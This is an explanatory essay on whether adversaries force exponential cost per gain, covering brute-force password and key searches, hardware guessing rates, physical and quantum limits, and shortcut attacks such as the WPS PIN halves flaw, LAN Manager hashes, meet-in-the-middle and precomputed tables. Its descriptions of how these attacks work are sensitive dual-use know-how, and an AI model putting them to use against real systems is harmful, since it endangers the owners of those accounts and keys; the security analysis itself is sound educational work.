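# When each gain in security costs exponentially more: password guessing, replicators and arms races

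## The claim that an adversary makes each gain cost exponentially more

In some contests between an attacker and a defender, each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the effort the previous one took. Password guessing is the standard example. Suppose a computer picks each character of a password at random from the 95 that a standard keyboard can type. A guesser with no clues can only try the possibilities one by one until one works, which security engineers call brute-force search. Each additional random character multiplies the number of possibilities, and therefore the guesser's work, by 95.

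The same arithmetic applies to replicators, such as computer worms and bacteria, which make copies of themselves that can also copy themselves. If a replicator doubles in number every day, waiting another ten days leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many copies to remove.

The search space is the set of all candidates a searcher may have to try. A password of n random keyboard characters has a search space of 95ⁿ, and a guesser will on average try about half of these candidates before finding the right one. Such numbers soon become too long to write out, so cryptographers count doublings instead. Each bit of security doubles the attacker's expected work, so a random keyboard character adds about 6.6 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this scale to define the *security strength* of whole systems, where n bits means that breaking the system takes roughly 2ⁿ operations.

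Exponential expense means that each equal step of gain multiplies the cost by a fixed factor. The same relation gives logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of gain. If n steps cost C = c·bⁿ, then a budget of C buys n = log(C/c)/log(b) steps. Two milder patterns are linear returns, where the gain is proportional to the spending, and power-law returns, where multiplying the spending by a fixed factor multiplies the gain by a fixed factor, usually a smaller one. Under square-root returns, which follow a power law, four times the spending brings twice the gain. All three rows below start from a gain of 1 at a spending of 1.

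| Returns | Gain from spending s | What one doubling of spending does | Gain after ten doublings | Rise in spending that takes the gain from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | s | doubles the gain | 1,024 | 2-fold |
| Power law (square root) | √s | multiplies the gain by 1.41 | 32 | 4-fold |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂ s | adds 1 to the gain | 11 | 1,024-fold |

The square-root and logarithmic spenders are easy to confuse over a short range, because the gap between them becomes large only at higher spending. At 64 times the original spending, the square-root spender has a gain of 8 and the logarithmic spender a gain of 7, and at lower spending the logarithmic spender is often ahead.

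The idea that adversaries in particular force exponential expense appears in a single line by Oly Sourbut, who writes about AI safety. In an online post asking whether thinking longer about a decision has logarithmic returns, Sourbut remarks that "adversarial exponentials might force exponential expense per gain" and gives two examples, combatting replicators and brute-forcing passwords. The remark is an undeveloped suggestion in a list of ideas that Sourbut left out of the main text as "too woolly or not quite the right shape".

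Some of the ideas in the main text had much more support. In the simplest model there, a planner generates k proposals and keeps the best one. Let X be the quality of a single proposal, and suppose that outstanding proposals are rare enough for the average E[e^(tX)] to be finite for some positive t. Sourbut proves that the expected quality of the best proposal is then at most (ln k + ln E[e^(tX)])/t. This bound depends on k only through ln k, so each doubling of k raises it by the same amount. But nobody is working against this planner. Gains are hard to get because good proposals are rare, whereas a password is hard to guess because somebody made it long.

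Ignorance about a problem's difficulty can also produce this curve without an adversary. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns* and its companion essays, considers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten. If a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 1,024 days, and the solution seems equally likely to come in each doubling of that time, then the chance of solving it within z days is log(z)/log(1,024). Each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to that chance. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a research field. If the difficulties of its problems spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, then each doubling of total resources adds about the same value in solved problems.

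These assumptions concern how problems are distributed, and other assumptions give other curves. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's count of leading contributors to scientific fields, which found logarithmic growth in mature fields and square-root growth in young ones. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives a power law from opportunities that follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme cases. Logarithmic returns are therefore fairly common without an adversary, but not inevitable. If an adversary makes them more likely, it must do so through some mechanism.

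### The argument in four premises

Sourbut did not spell the mechanism out, but the two examples have enough in common to reconstruct one:

1. Each equal step (one more random character, one more day of delay) multiplies the number of candidates or copies by a fixed factor.
2. Whoever pays has to deal with the candidates or copies one at a time, at about the same cost for each.
3. No shortcut lets the payer skip most of them.
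4. The step is the right unit in which to measure the gain.

Each unit of gain therefore takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the one before. The argument is valid, but each premise can fail separately. If a patch closes the hole in every machine at once, the defender doesn't have to hunt down worms one by one, and the effort no longer depends on the number of copies. If a guesser can confirm the first character of a password before moving on to the next, the work for each character is added rather than multiplied.

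Much of this reasoning dates from 1955, when John Nash, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to the US National Security Agency (NSA) about ciphers. *John Nash on cryptography* transcribes the letters. Nash supposed that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, a string of r binary digits. A large r makes it impractical to try all 2ʳ keys, but Nash saw that the enemy may have a faster method. In cruder ciphers, such as those that swap one letter for another, the enemy can work out the key "piece meal", and the work grows only as r² or r³. Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, where the parts of the key interact, the work grows exponentially with the length of the key, though he did not expect anyone to prove it.

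Nash's own encryption machine is a warning against assuming that no shortcut exists. The NSA judged in an internal note that its principle "affords only limited security". After the agency declassified Nash's letters, the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir reported their and their students' findings in *The Cryptography of John Nash*. For a version with 256 storage positions, the key is almost 4,000 bits long, so the number of possible keys has some 1,200 digits. Yet an attacker who can feed chosen messages into the machine can break it without searching through those keys, using time and data that grow only as the square of the number of positions. The square of 256 is 65,536, and even multiplied by a generous constant, that is a trivial amount of work for a computer.

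### What counts as one unit of gain

Suppose a safe has a random four-digit code and no limit on tries. There are 10,000 possible codes. A thief with time for 1,000 tries has a 10 per cent chance of opening it, and a thief with time for 2,000 has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of success grows linearly with the number of tries until it reaches certainty. Each failure also raises the chance that the next try will work, from one in 10,000 at the start to one in 5,000 after 5,000 failures.

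The thief's progress can also be measured by the number of digits in the longest code he is sure to crack. With 10,000 tries, he is sure to open any four-digit safe. He needs 100,000 tries to be sure of opening a five-digit safe, and a million for a six-digit one. Measured this way, his returns grow logarithmically with the number of tries. The thief and the locks are the same as in the earlier description, and only the measure of success is different.

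Cryptographers define bits of security so that the limit on an attacker's chance of success is proportional to the attack's running time. For problems where the attacker can check whether an answer is right, *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) gives the standard measure as log₂(T/ε), where T is the running time of an attack and ε is its chance of success. A system's security is the lowest value that any attack achieves. An attack that takes one second and works one time in a thousand therefore counts the same as one that takes a thousand seconds and nearly always works, since the attacker can repeat the quick one. Against n bits of security, an attack with running time T has at most a T/2ⁿ chance of success. Doubling T doubles this limit, and adding one bit halves it.

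The chance of success can again grow logarithmically with the number of tries if the thief does not know how long the code is. Suppose every length from one to ten digits is equally likely, and the thief starts with the shortest. Every tenfold increase in tries then covers roughly one more length and adds about a tenth to the chance of success. This is a version of Cotton-Barratt's problem of unknown difficulty. The curve results from the thief's ignorance of the size of the search space, and would be the same even if the length had been set by accident.

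More generally, a search in which n steps cost bⁿ can have any of the returns in the table, depending on how much the steps are worth. If each step is worth as much as the last, the returns are logarithmic. If the total value of n steps grows as bⁿ, the returns are linear, and if it grows as the square root of bⁿ, they are square-root. The first three premises determine only the cost of the steps, not their value.

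Sourbut concedes in a note to the list that the gains in all of its examples look uniform or uneven depending on the scale used for output, so the thesis depends on whether that scale is "natural". For secrets, the natural scale seems to depend on who is deciding what. Someone buying a lock chooses the number of digits and wants to know how much harder one more digit makes the thief's job. The exponential is exactly the right description for that decision. A thief facing a lock that is already on the door wants to get in, and the chance of that rises linearly with effort. The thief's own returns become logarithmic only under a further condition, for instance that the thief is working up through safes with longer and longer codes and each extra digit guards the same extra amount of money.

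Replicators fit the premise about units less well, because the step is a day of delay, which is odd to call a gain. A defender who acts on the first day may have only one copy to remove. The total work of removal grows exponentially with the delay, even if each copy always takes the same effort to remove.

The attacker's effort can also be measured in different units. One of NIST's definitions uses "basic operations of some sort", which leaves open which resources to count. In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) estimate the effort needed to break ML-KEM-768, an encryption scheme that NIST has standardised to withstand quantum computers. They put it at 186 bits if they count only computing time, slightly below the 192 bits of the older cipher that serves as its benchmark, and at 318 bits if they give memory the same weight as time. The effort grows exponentially on both measures but at different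 rates, so the choice matters a good deal for ranking two schemes and hardly at all for the claim that the growth is exponential.

### Who pays, and at what rate

"Exponential expense" does not by itself settle which side has the easier task, because it can fall on either side. In Sourbut's password example, the attacker does the guessing, so the defender benefits when each gain takes exponentially more effort. The same formula is usually bad for the defender in the replicator example, where the defender is usually the one clearing them up. Both sides may also face it, as when attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws and each further flaw takes either of them a multiple of the effort needed for the last.

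A useful measure is the cost exchange rate, which is how much the attacker's cost rises for each unit the defender spends, or the reverse. Security engineers have long considered a similar idea. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic list of such principles included the "work factor", the idea that stronger measures should make more work for the attacker. They took it from physical security and thought it applied only "imperfectly" to computers.

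The rate is easiest to calculate in cryptography. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) looked for a way for two people who had never met to communicate privately over a line that anyone could tap. They judged each design by how much computation it required of the users and of the eavesdropper.

As an illustration, Diffie and Hellman described a design that they called useless. It scrambles a message of n bits by multiplying it by a large table of ones and zeros, which takes the users about n² operations. An eavesdropper has to invert the table, which takes about n³. The eavesdropper therefore does at most n times as much work as the users, so making snooping a million times as much work as legitimate use would require blocks of a million bits.

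Ralph Merkle had a better scheme, in which the users' effort grows as n and the eavesdropper's as n², so doubling the users' effort quadruples the eavesdropper's. But the users must transmit n potential keys before they can settle on one. If that traffic is limited to one megabit, the eavesdropper needs only about 10,000 times as much effort as the users, which is too small an advantage for most purposes. *A matter of agreement* (2016) reports that Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody-Ghidary proved in 2008 that no scheme of Merkle's kind can provide more than a quadratic advantage, at least in the idealised setting where the scrambling function behaves like a perfectly random one.

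With the best attack known in 1976, the eavesdropper's work in Diffie and Hellman's own proposal grew exponentially with the user's. Each user raises a fixed number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime is b bits long, this takes at most 2b multiplications, while recovering the secret power by that attack took about 2^(b/2) operations. With b at 200, the user needs at most 400 multiplications and the eavesdropper roughly 10³⁰ operations. Adding two bits to the prime gives the user about four more multiplications and doubles the eavesdropper's work. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they had no proof that a much faster method did not exist. Faster methods were later found, and a 200-bit prime is now far too short.

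All three designs face an eavesdropper, but only in the last does the eavesdropper's work grow exponentially with the users' effort. An adversary alone is therefore not enough to produce exponential growth. The defender also has to find a task that is easy to do but hard to undo, and then hope that nobody discovers a shortcut.

Military strategists study a related question, the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as the comparative investment each side needs to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) mentions that some people infer an advantage for offence if defenders spend more than attackers, but cautions that offence can be expensive too and that estimates of the costs vary widely. A defender can also have a good exchange rate but invest too little in total to be secure. Each random character added to a password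 multiplies the attacker's work by 95 for one extra keystroke, which is about as good a rate as any defender could want. But a password of three random characters has only 857,375 possible values, and a computer with a stolen copy of the password file may be able to try them all in less than a second.

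## Random secrets: each added character multiplies the attacker's work

The number of random characters needed depends on how fast the attacker can guess. If a computer draws n characters independently and uniformly from an alphabet of m symbols, all N = mⁿ strings are equally likely. Whatever order the attacker tries them in, the right one is equally likely to be at any position, so the average number of guesses is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about half the possible strings.

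For eight characters from the 95 on a keyboard, St.Clair, Johansen and colleagues, in *Password Exhaustion*, put this average at 3.3 × 10¹⁵ tries. An attacker who makes a trillion guesses a second would need about 55 minutes on average and under two hours at worst. The worst case grows quickly with length:

| Random characters | Possible passwords | Bits | Time to try them all at a trillion guesses a second |
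|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 52.6 | 1.8 hours |
| 9 | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 59.1 | 7.3 days |
| 10 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 65.7 | 1.9 years |
| 11 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 72.3 | 180 years |
| 12 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 78.8 | 17,000 years |

A trillion guesses a second is a realistic speed for an offline attack, in which the attacker has stolen a file of password hashes and no server can limit the number of tries. A hash is a scrambled version of the password that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so the attacker hashes one guess after another and looks for a match. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports measurements by a research team at Specops, a password security company. A single Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gamers, tried 340 billion passwords a second against NTLM, a fast hash used in Windows. Three of these cards would exceed a trillion. At the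 price of about $4,000 a card given in HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5090 Can Smoke An 8-Digit Password*, they would cost $12,000. (The speed falls sharply if the defender has chosen a hash that is slow on purpose, which has costs of its own.)

More expensive chips aren't necessarily better at guessing passwords. In the same tests, Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that costs about $30,000, managed only 218 billion guesses a second. Password cracking needs 32-bit integer arithmetic, but the H200's designers devoted most of the chip to the kinds of arithmetic that AI models use. Current spending on AI data centres therefore adds less guessing power than the amount of money would suggest.

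### The largest searches

The best-documented searches are for cipher keys, which computers generate at random. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which allows 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys, only about eleven times the number of random eight-character passwords. From the start, critics called the key too short. Richard Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the machines they proposed for breaking it, beginning with Diffie and Hellman's 1977 design for a $20 million machine that would find one key a day.

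Michael Wiener produced a more detailed design in 1993. He estimated that a $100,000 machine would find a key in 35 hours, a $1 million machine in 3.5 hours, and a $10 million machine in 21 minutes. Ten times the money cuts the time to a tenth because the machines can divide the keys among themselves and never need to communicate. Returns are therefore linear against a key of fixed length, as they were for the thief at the four-digit safe.

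Nobody outside government is known to have built such a machine before 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, built one to disprove official claims that DES was hard to break. The machine consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, and it cost less than $250,000. It tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message after 56 hours.

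The contest was one of a series that the company RSA set for keys of different lengths. Most of the other winners were volunteers who lent their computers' idle time, many through a group called distributed.net.

| Solved | Key length | Searchers | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days | 58% |
| October 1997 | 56 bits | distributed.net, tens of thousands of machines | 250 days | 47% |
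| February 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | distributed.net | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% |
| July 2002 | 64 bits | distributed.net, 331,252 participants | 1,757 days | 85% |

The shares in the last column differ because of luck. The volunteers of February 1998 searched 88 per cent of the keys and EFF's machine only a quarter, but this difference equals less than two bits of key length. Hardware and the number of computers mattered more. The time to find a 56-bit key fell from 250 days to 22 hours in fifteen months.

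Lengthening the key from 56 to 64 bits then added more work than faster computers and new volunteers could offset. According to *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002), the volunteers tested almost 1.6 × 10¹⁹ keys before they found the 64-bit key, about 465 times as many as in the 56-bit search of 1997. They tested keys nearly 70 times as fast on average, but the search still took seven times as long.

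The next contest key had 72 bits. At its peak speed in 2002, distributed.net would have needed about 550 years to try every possible key, so a contributor to a cryptography mailing list expected nobody to attack it for a while. In *RSA's RC5-64 Secret Key Challenge has been solved*, John Gilmore (2002), who had led EFF's project, replied that the search was worth starting because computers were "getting exponentially faster" and people tend to underestimate such processes. The search did speed up. At their pace in mid-2025, the volunteers needed about 36 more years to finish, for a total of just under 60. But by March 2026, after 23 years, they had tried less than 16 per cent of the keys and had not found the right one.

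### What money can buy today

Bitcoin gives a better idea than volunteers do of what a rich attacker could do, because its network pays people to run a brute-force search. Computers called miners maintain the currency's records by hashing one candidate after another, looking for a result below a set threshold, and each success earns their owners new bitcoins. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives an average of 1,038 exahashes, or about 10²¹ hashes, a second for the second half of November 2026. At that rate, the miners would compute roughly 2⁹⁵ hashes in a year, and their owners would receive new coins worth about $10 billion at that month's prices.

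At this speed, cracking a random twelve-character password would take less than nine minutes instead of 17,000 years. Mining chips can compute only Bitcoin's own hash, so nobody can use them to crack a password file, but someone with $10 billion a year could in principle build a similar industry for another hash. An estimate of cracking time therefore means little without the attacker's budget.

The price per guess is easier to reason with. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) gives miners' gross revenue for each exahash per second of capacity. Dividing a day's hashes by a day's revenue gives about 2⁶¹ hashes per dollar, which is roughly the price at which people are willing to run such machines. If testing a password cost the same as computing one of these hashes, one dollar would cover every nine-character random password, a million dollars every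 twelve-character one and a trillion dollars every 15-character one. The returns are logarithmic, as in Sourbut's example, with each thousandfold increase in the budget adding ten bits, or one and a half characters.

A 128-bit key, the usual minimum for new systems, is far outside this range. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at the same price would cost about $10²⁰, around a million times the world's yearly economic output. The Bitcoin network would need about ten billion years. A random password needs 20 characters to be as hard to guess.

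### Physical limits

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information in a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A conventional computer that counts through a search space must overwrite at least one bit for each new candidate, so it uses at least this much energy per candidate, in addition to the energy needed to test it.

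For 128 bits the total is about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, a little under one per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. The limit on counting therefore does not rule out a 128-bit search. The inefficiency of actual machines protects such keys. An efficient Bitcoin miner uses a little over ten joules for a trillion hashes, so each hash takes billions of times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A conventional chip can never close that gap completely, because it has to overwrite many thousands of bits to test each candidate.

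Landauer's limit rules out trying every 256-bit secret on an ordinary computer. Just counting to 2²⁵⁶ at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would need more than 10²² years to give off. Running the computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, would cut the energy by a factor of about 110, equivalent to shortening the secret by less than seven bits. The only known way around the limit is reversible computing, which in principle avoids it by never erasing anything. A reversible computer would still need time and hardware for each of the 2²⁵⁶ candidates.

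### Why cheaper computing does not change the picture

Computing also improves exponentially, which erodes the defender's advantage, but only by one bit each time the price of a guess halves. If that price halves every h years, a fixed budget that covers k bits today will cover k + t/h bits after t years. The number of bits the attacker can cover therefore grows linearly, and the defender can match it by adding one bit every h years.

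Comparing EFF's machine with the Bitcoin miners gives a rough value for h, since both use chips built for a single task. If EFF's machine had run without a break for three years, it would have tested about 2⁴⁵ keys per dollar of its purchase price. Miners now compute about 2⁶¹ hashes per dollar. The two tasks differ, and the figure for EFF leaves out electricity, but the comparison suggests a gain of about 16 bits in 28 years, which means the cost per guess halved every 21 months. A defender could have offset the entire gain by adding three random characters to each password.

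Predictions of falling prices have a mixed record. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) found that earlier forecasts of the cost of a DES machine had been "dead-on", but that seems generous to at least one of them. Wiener's 1993 design was supposed to test about eight times as many keys per second for each dollar as EFF achieved five years later, by Clayton's figures, although Wiener's price excluded half a million dollars in design costs. Growth in search speed can also stall. The speed of the Bitcoin network rose about 2,400-fold, or 11 bits, in the ten years to January 2025, according to *Verifiable brute force strength*, an online collection of search speeds, and part of that rise came from higher spending. But the network's difficulty setting, which follows its speed, was about 5 per cent lower at the end of October 2026 than a year earlier, EconoTimes reports.

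But the defender has to keep adding bits, and DES is the standard example of what happens when that isn't done. Its key stayed at 56 bits for more than two decades while the price of a search kept falling. At Bitcoin miners' prices, 2⁵⁶ trials would now cost about three cents. Some organisations still use Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol based on DES. In January 2026 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, released tables that let anyone recover its keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. Mandiant computed the tables in advance, so much of the search is done only once and can be reused against every target. The company attributes the protocol's survival to inertia and the lack of a demonstrated immediate risk.

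St.Clair and colleagues similarly predicted that by May 2016 a typical user would have enough computing power to break a perfectly random eight-character password, and concluded that systems open to offline attack would become obsolete. A single RTX 5090 can now try all such passwords against a fast hash in about five and a half hours. But their conclusion also depends on people being unable to cope with more randomness than eight characters hold. That may be true of passwords that people memorise, but not of those that software generates and stores, and nobody has to memorise a cipher key.

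A secret that must last needs a long enough key from the start. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and wait for computing to get cheaper, and nobody can lengthen the key of a message that has already been sent. If the price of computing kept halving every 21 months, fifty years of secrecy would take about 29 extra bits. Clayton cites a 1996 report in which seven cryptographers recommended 90-bit keys for protection against major governments for the foreseeable future. The Bitcoin network now computes 2⁹⁰ hashes in two weeks. At that rate, trying every 128-bit key would take ten billion years.

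### Quantum search

Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer could search N candidates in about √N steps, even with no clue about where to look. This halves the exponent, so finding a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

The machine starts in a combination of all N candidates, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of a candidate's amplitude is the probability of finding that candidate when somebody measures the machine. Each step of Grover's algorithm tests all the candidates together and increases the right one's amplitude, by about 2/√N per step early in the search. After roughly (π/4)√N steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly reveal the right candidate. As long as k is much smaller than √N, the algorithm's chance of success after k steps is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for an ordinary guesser after k guesses.

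Early in a run, the chance of success grows with the square of the number of steps, so half as many steps give only a quarter of the chance. Two machines that each run for half the time therefore do worse than one machine that runs for all of it. If M machines divide the N candidates among themselves, each needs about √(N/M) steps. The search is then only √M times faster, so a hundred machines are ten times as fast as one. Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no other way of dividing the work does substantially better.

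A quantum computer running a million steps a second would take about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key. Even that speed would be extremely fast, since every step has to carry out the whole cipher. Finding the key within one year would take 460,000² machines, or about 210 billion. An ordinary search that took 460,000 years on one machine would need only 460,000 machines to finish in a year.

For a quantum attacker with unlimited time, the work still grows exponentially with the length of the secret, but with a smaller base. Each extra bit multiplies the work by 1.41 instead of 2, and each random keyboard character multiplies it by 9.7 instead of 95. Doubling the key's length restores the original margin.

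### What the defender pays

A longer key takes very little extra computation to use. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The defender therefore does about 40 per cent more work with the longer key, while an attacker who tries every key does 2¹²⁸ times as much. Lengthening a stored password from eight random characters to twelve takes four more bytes of storage and multiplies the attacker's work by 81 million.

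Random secrets thus fit Sourbut's remark best. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of bits, while the defender's work grows at most in proportion to it, and each bit adds little. This holds only if the secret is really random, which passwords that people choose are not, and if the attacker cannot test part of a guess separately from the rest.

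## When a search can be done one part at a time

A secret of n parts with m options each can take up to mⁿ tries to guess only if a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it is wrong. Suppose a safe has ten dials with ten digits each, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. A thief can solve the dials one at a time and open the safe in at most 100 tries instead of ten billion. The maximum number of tries falls from mⁿ to m × n, so it grows only in proportion to the secret's length.

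Many real flaws let the attacker check groups of parts but not single ones. The total number of tries is then the sum of the tries for each group, and the largest group accounts for most of it. If the thief can check a ten-digit code in two halves of five digits, the search takes at most 10⁵ + 10⁵ = 200,000 tries.

Comparing hashes instead of passwords normally removes such clues. Changing one character of the input changes about half the bits of a good hash, so a guess with eleven of twelve characters right looks as wrong as a guess with none right.

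Tying the parts together still doesn't prove that the search must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science, held that some searches must. It concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no variables and many rules that each link up to three of them, and it held that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, when the hypothesis was 27 years old, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies have computer-checked proofs, but that OpenAI's covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Such a disproof does not by itself break any cipher. It concerns how the time grows for very large puzzles, and a cipher with a 128-bit key turns into a puzzle with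 thousands of variables.

### A PIN checked in halves

Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), which the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced in 2007, lets people connect a device to a wireless network without typing a long passphrase. One of its methods uses an eight-digit PIN, often printed on the router's label. Anyone who supplies the right PIN receives the passphrase.

The last digit is a checksum, which anyone can calculate from the other seven, so there are ten million valid PINs. Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, found that one try usually took between half a second and three seconds. At 1.3 seconds each, trying all ten million would take 150 days.

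But the router checks the PIN in two halves. It ends the exchange immediately if the first four digits are wrong, and at a later message if only the last four are. The attacker therefore needs at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the second, where the checksum fixes one digit. Those 11,000 tries take just under four hours, and an average attack takes half as long.

Viehböck wrote a program to test this on several routers. In the run printed in the paper, the program found the first half of the PIN, 1867, on its 1,868th try and the rest after 409 more. At a little over a second per try, that is about 40 minutes. The router then sent back a 61-character passphrase that began "really_really_long" and would have been hopeless to search for directly.

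Some routers stopped accepting PINs for a while after several failures. A one-hour pause after every five tries would lengthen the attack from four hours to 92 days, which Viehböck still thought a determined attacker might manage. An attacker who had to guess the whole PIN at once would need almost 230 years with the same pause. The pause multiplies the time by the same factor in both cases, so the difference comes from being able to guess the PIN in parts.

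When the CERT Coordination Center published *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), it knew of no practical solution and advised people to switch WPS off. One manufacturer, Technicolor, planned to lock its routers after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset them.

Butler Lampson's *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983) describes how attackers found passwords on TENEX, a 1970s operating system. TENEX compared a submitted password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. It read the submitted password directly from the user's memory, which the computer divided into pages. An attacker could put the first character at the very end of one page and leave the next page unassigned. If that character was wrong, TENEX reported a bad password after a three-second delay. If it was right, TENEX tried to read the second character, reached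 the unassigned page and reported a different error. The attacker then shifted the password so that the second character was at the end of the page, and began guessing that one.

TENEX allowed 128 different characters, so guessing each character of a password took 64 tries on average. Finding an eight-character password one character at a time took about 512 tries, or less than half an hour even with the delays, whereas guessing all eight characters at once would have taken 3.6 × 10¹⁶ tries on average.

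Microsoft's LAN Manager hash, a 1980s method of storing passwords, had a similar flaw. It converted the password to capitals, padded it to 14 characters and cut it into two halves of seven, then used each half as a DES key to encrypt the same fixed text. With 69 possible symbols, there are 5.5 × 10²⁵ passwords of 14 characters but only 7.4 × 10¹² possible halves. An attacker can hash every possible half and compare each result with both parts of the stored hash. At a trillion guesses a second, this takes less than eight seconds, while trying every 14-character password would take 1.8 million years. Windows stored these hashes by default until Vista replaced XP in 2007.

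### Meeting in the middle

Attackers can sometimes divide a search even if the defender gives them no partial confirmation. Suppose a bank encrypts each message twice with DES, using two independent 56-bit keys. Diffie and Hellman showed in 1977 that the second encryption adds only about one bit of security, even though it raises the number of possible key combinations from 2⁵⁶ to 2¹¹².

The attacker starts with one message and its encrypted version. The attacker first encrypts the message with every possible first key and stores the 2⁵⁶ results, then decrypts the encrypted version with every possible second key and looks up each result in the stored list. The right pair of keys produces the same value in both steps. About 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs also match by chance, but checking them against a second message eliminates nearly all of them.

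The attack takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations. In general, an attacker who can store 2ᵏ entries can find two k-bit keys in about 2 × 2ᵏ operations instead of 2²ᵏ. For DES, those entries would fill about a million terabytes. Banks moved to three encryptions instead of two, which raises the work of this attack to about 2¹¹² operations. The attacker's work still grows exponentially with the number of encryptions, but more slowly than the total length of the keys suggests.

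Cryptographers still use this method to test modern ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The previous best attack had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a stored table. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give the table's entries the same labels for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. This and some further improvements made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about eight to ten bits. The attack does not work on the full cipher, and even against the weakened one the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

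In the same project, the model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The symmetry cut the expected work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but Anthropic notes that the larger keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

### Searching once and using the results many times

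An attacker who expects many targets can do most of the search in advance. Martin Hellman's *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (1980) shows how to do this without storing every answer. The attacker starts with a random key, encrypts a fixed message with it, turns the result into another key, and repeats this many times to form a chain of keys. The attacker builds many such chains and stores only the first and last keys of each. When somebody encrypts the same message with an unknown key, the attacker turns the result into a key and repeats the process until it reaches a stored end point, then recomputes that chain from its start to find the unknown key.

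For N possible keys, the preparation takes about N steps. After that, an attacker with M stored entries can find a key in T steps, where

T × M² = N².

If T and M are equal, both are N^(2/3). For DES this means about 170 billion entries and 170 billion steps per key, compared with 7.2 × 10¹⁶ steps for a full search. Mandiant's tables for the old Windows login protocol use a refinement of this method. *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Philippe Oechslin, 2003) introduced the refinement and showed that 1.4 gigabytes of tables were enough to crack 99.9 per cent of LAN Manager passwords made of letters and digits, in 13.6 seconds on average.

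Bernstein and Lange (2012) point out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that the standard definitions of security ignore the precomputation needed for an attack. Under these definitions, the security level of AES is far below the 2¹²⁸ that cryptographers often assume. By Hellman's formula, a suitable table of 2⁸⁵ entries would let an attacker find a 128-bit key in about 2⁸⁵ steps. The definitions count this attack because the table exists mathematically, even though preparing it would take 2¹²⁸ steps.

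A large number of targets helps even an attacker who has prepared nothing. If a stolen file contains the hashes of K passwords, the attacker can hash each guess once and compare it with all K. The first match comes after about N/K guesses, where N is the number of possible passwords. For random eight-character passwords, N is 6.6 × 10¹⁵, so with a million hashes the attacker can expect the first match after 6.6 billion guesses, which takes less than a hundredth of a second at a trillion guesses a second. If any account will do, having a million targets reduces security by about 20 bits.

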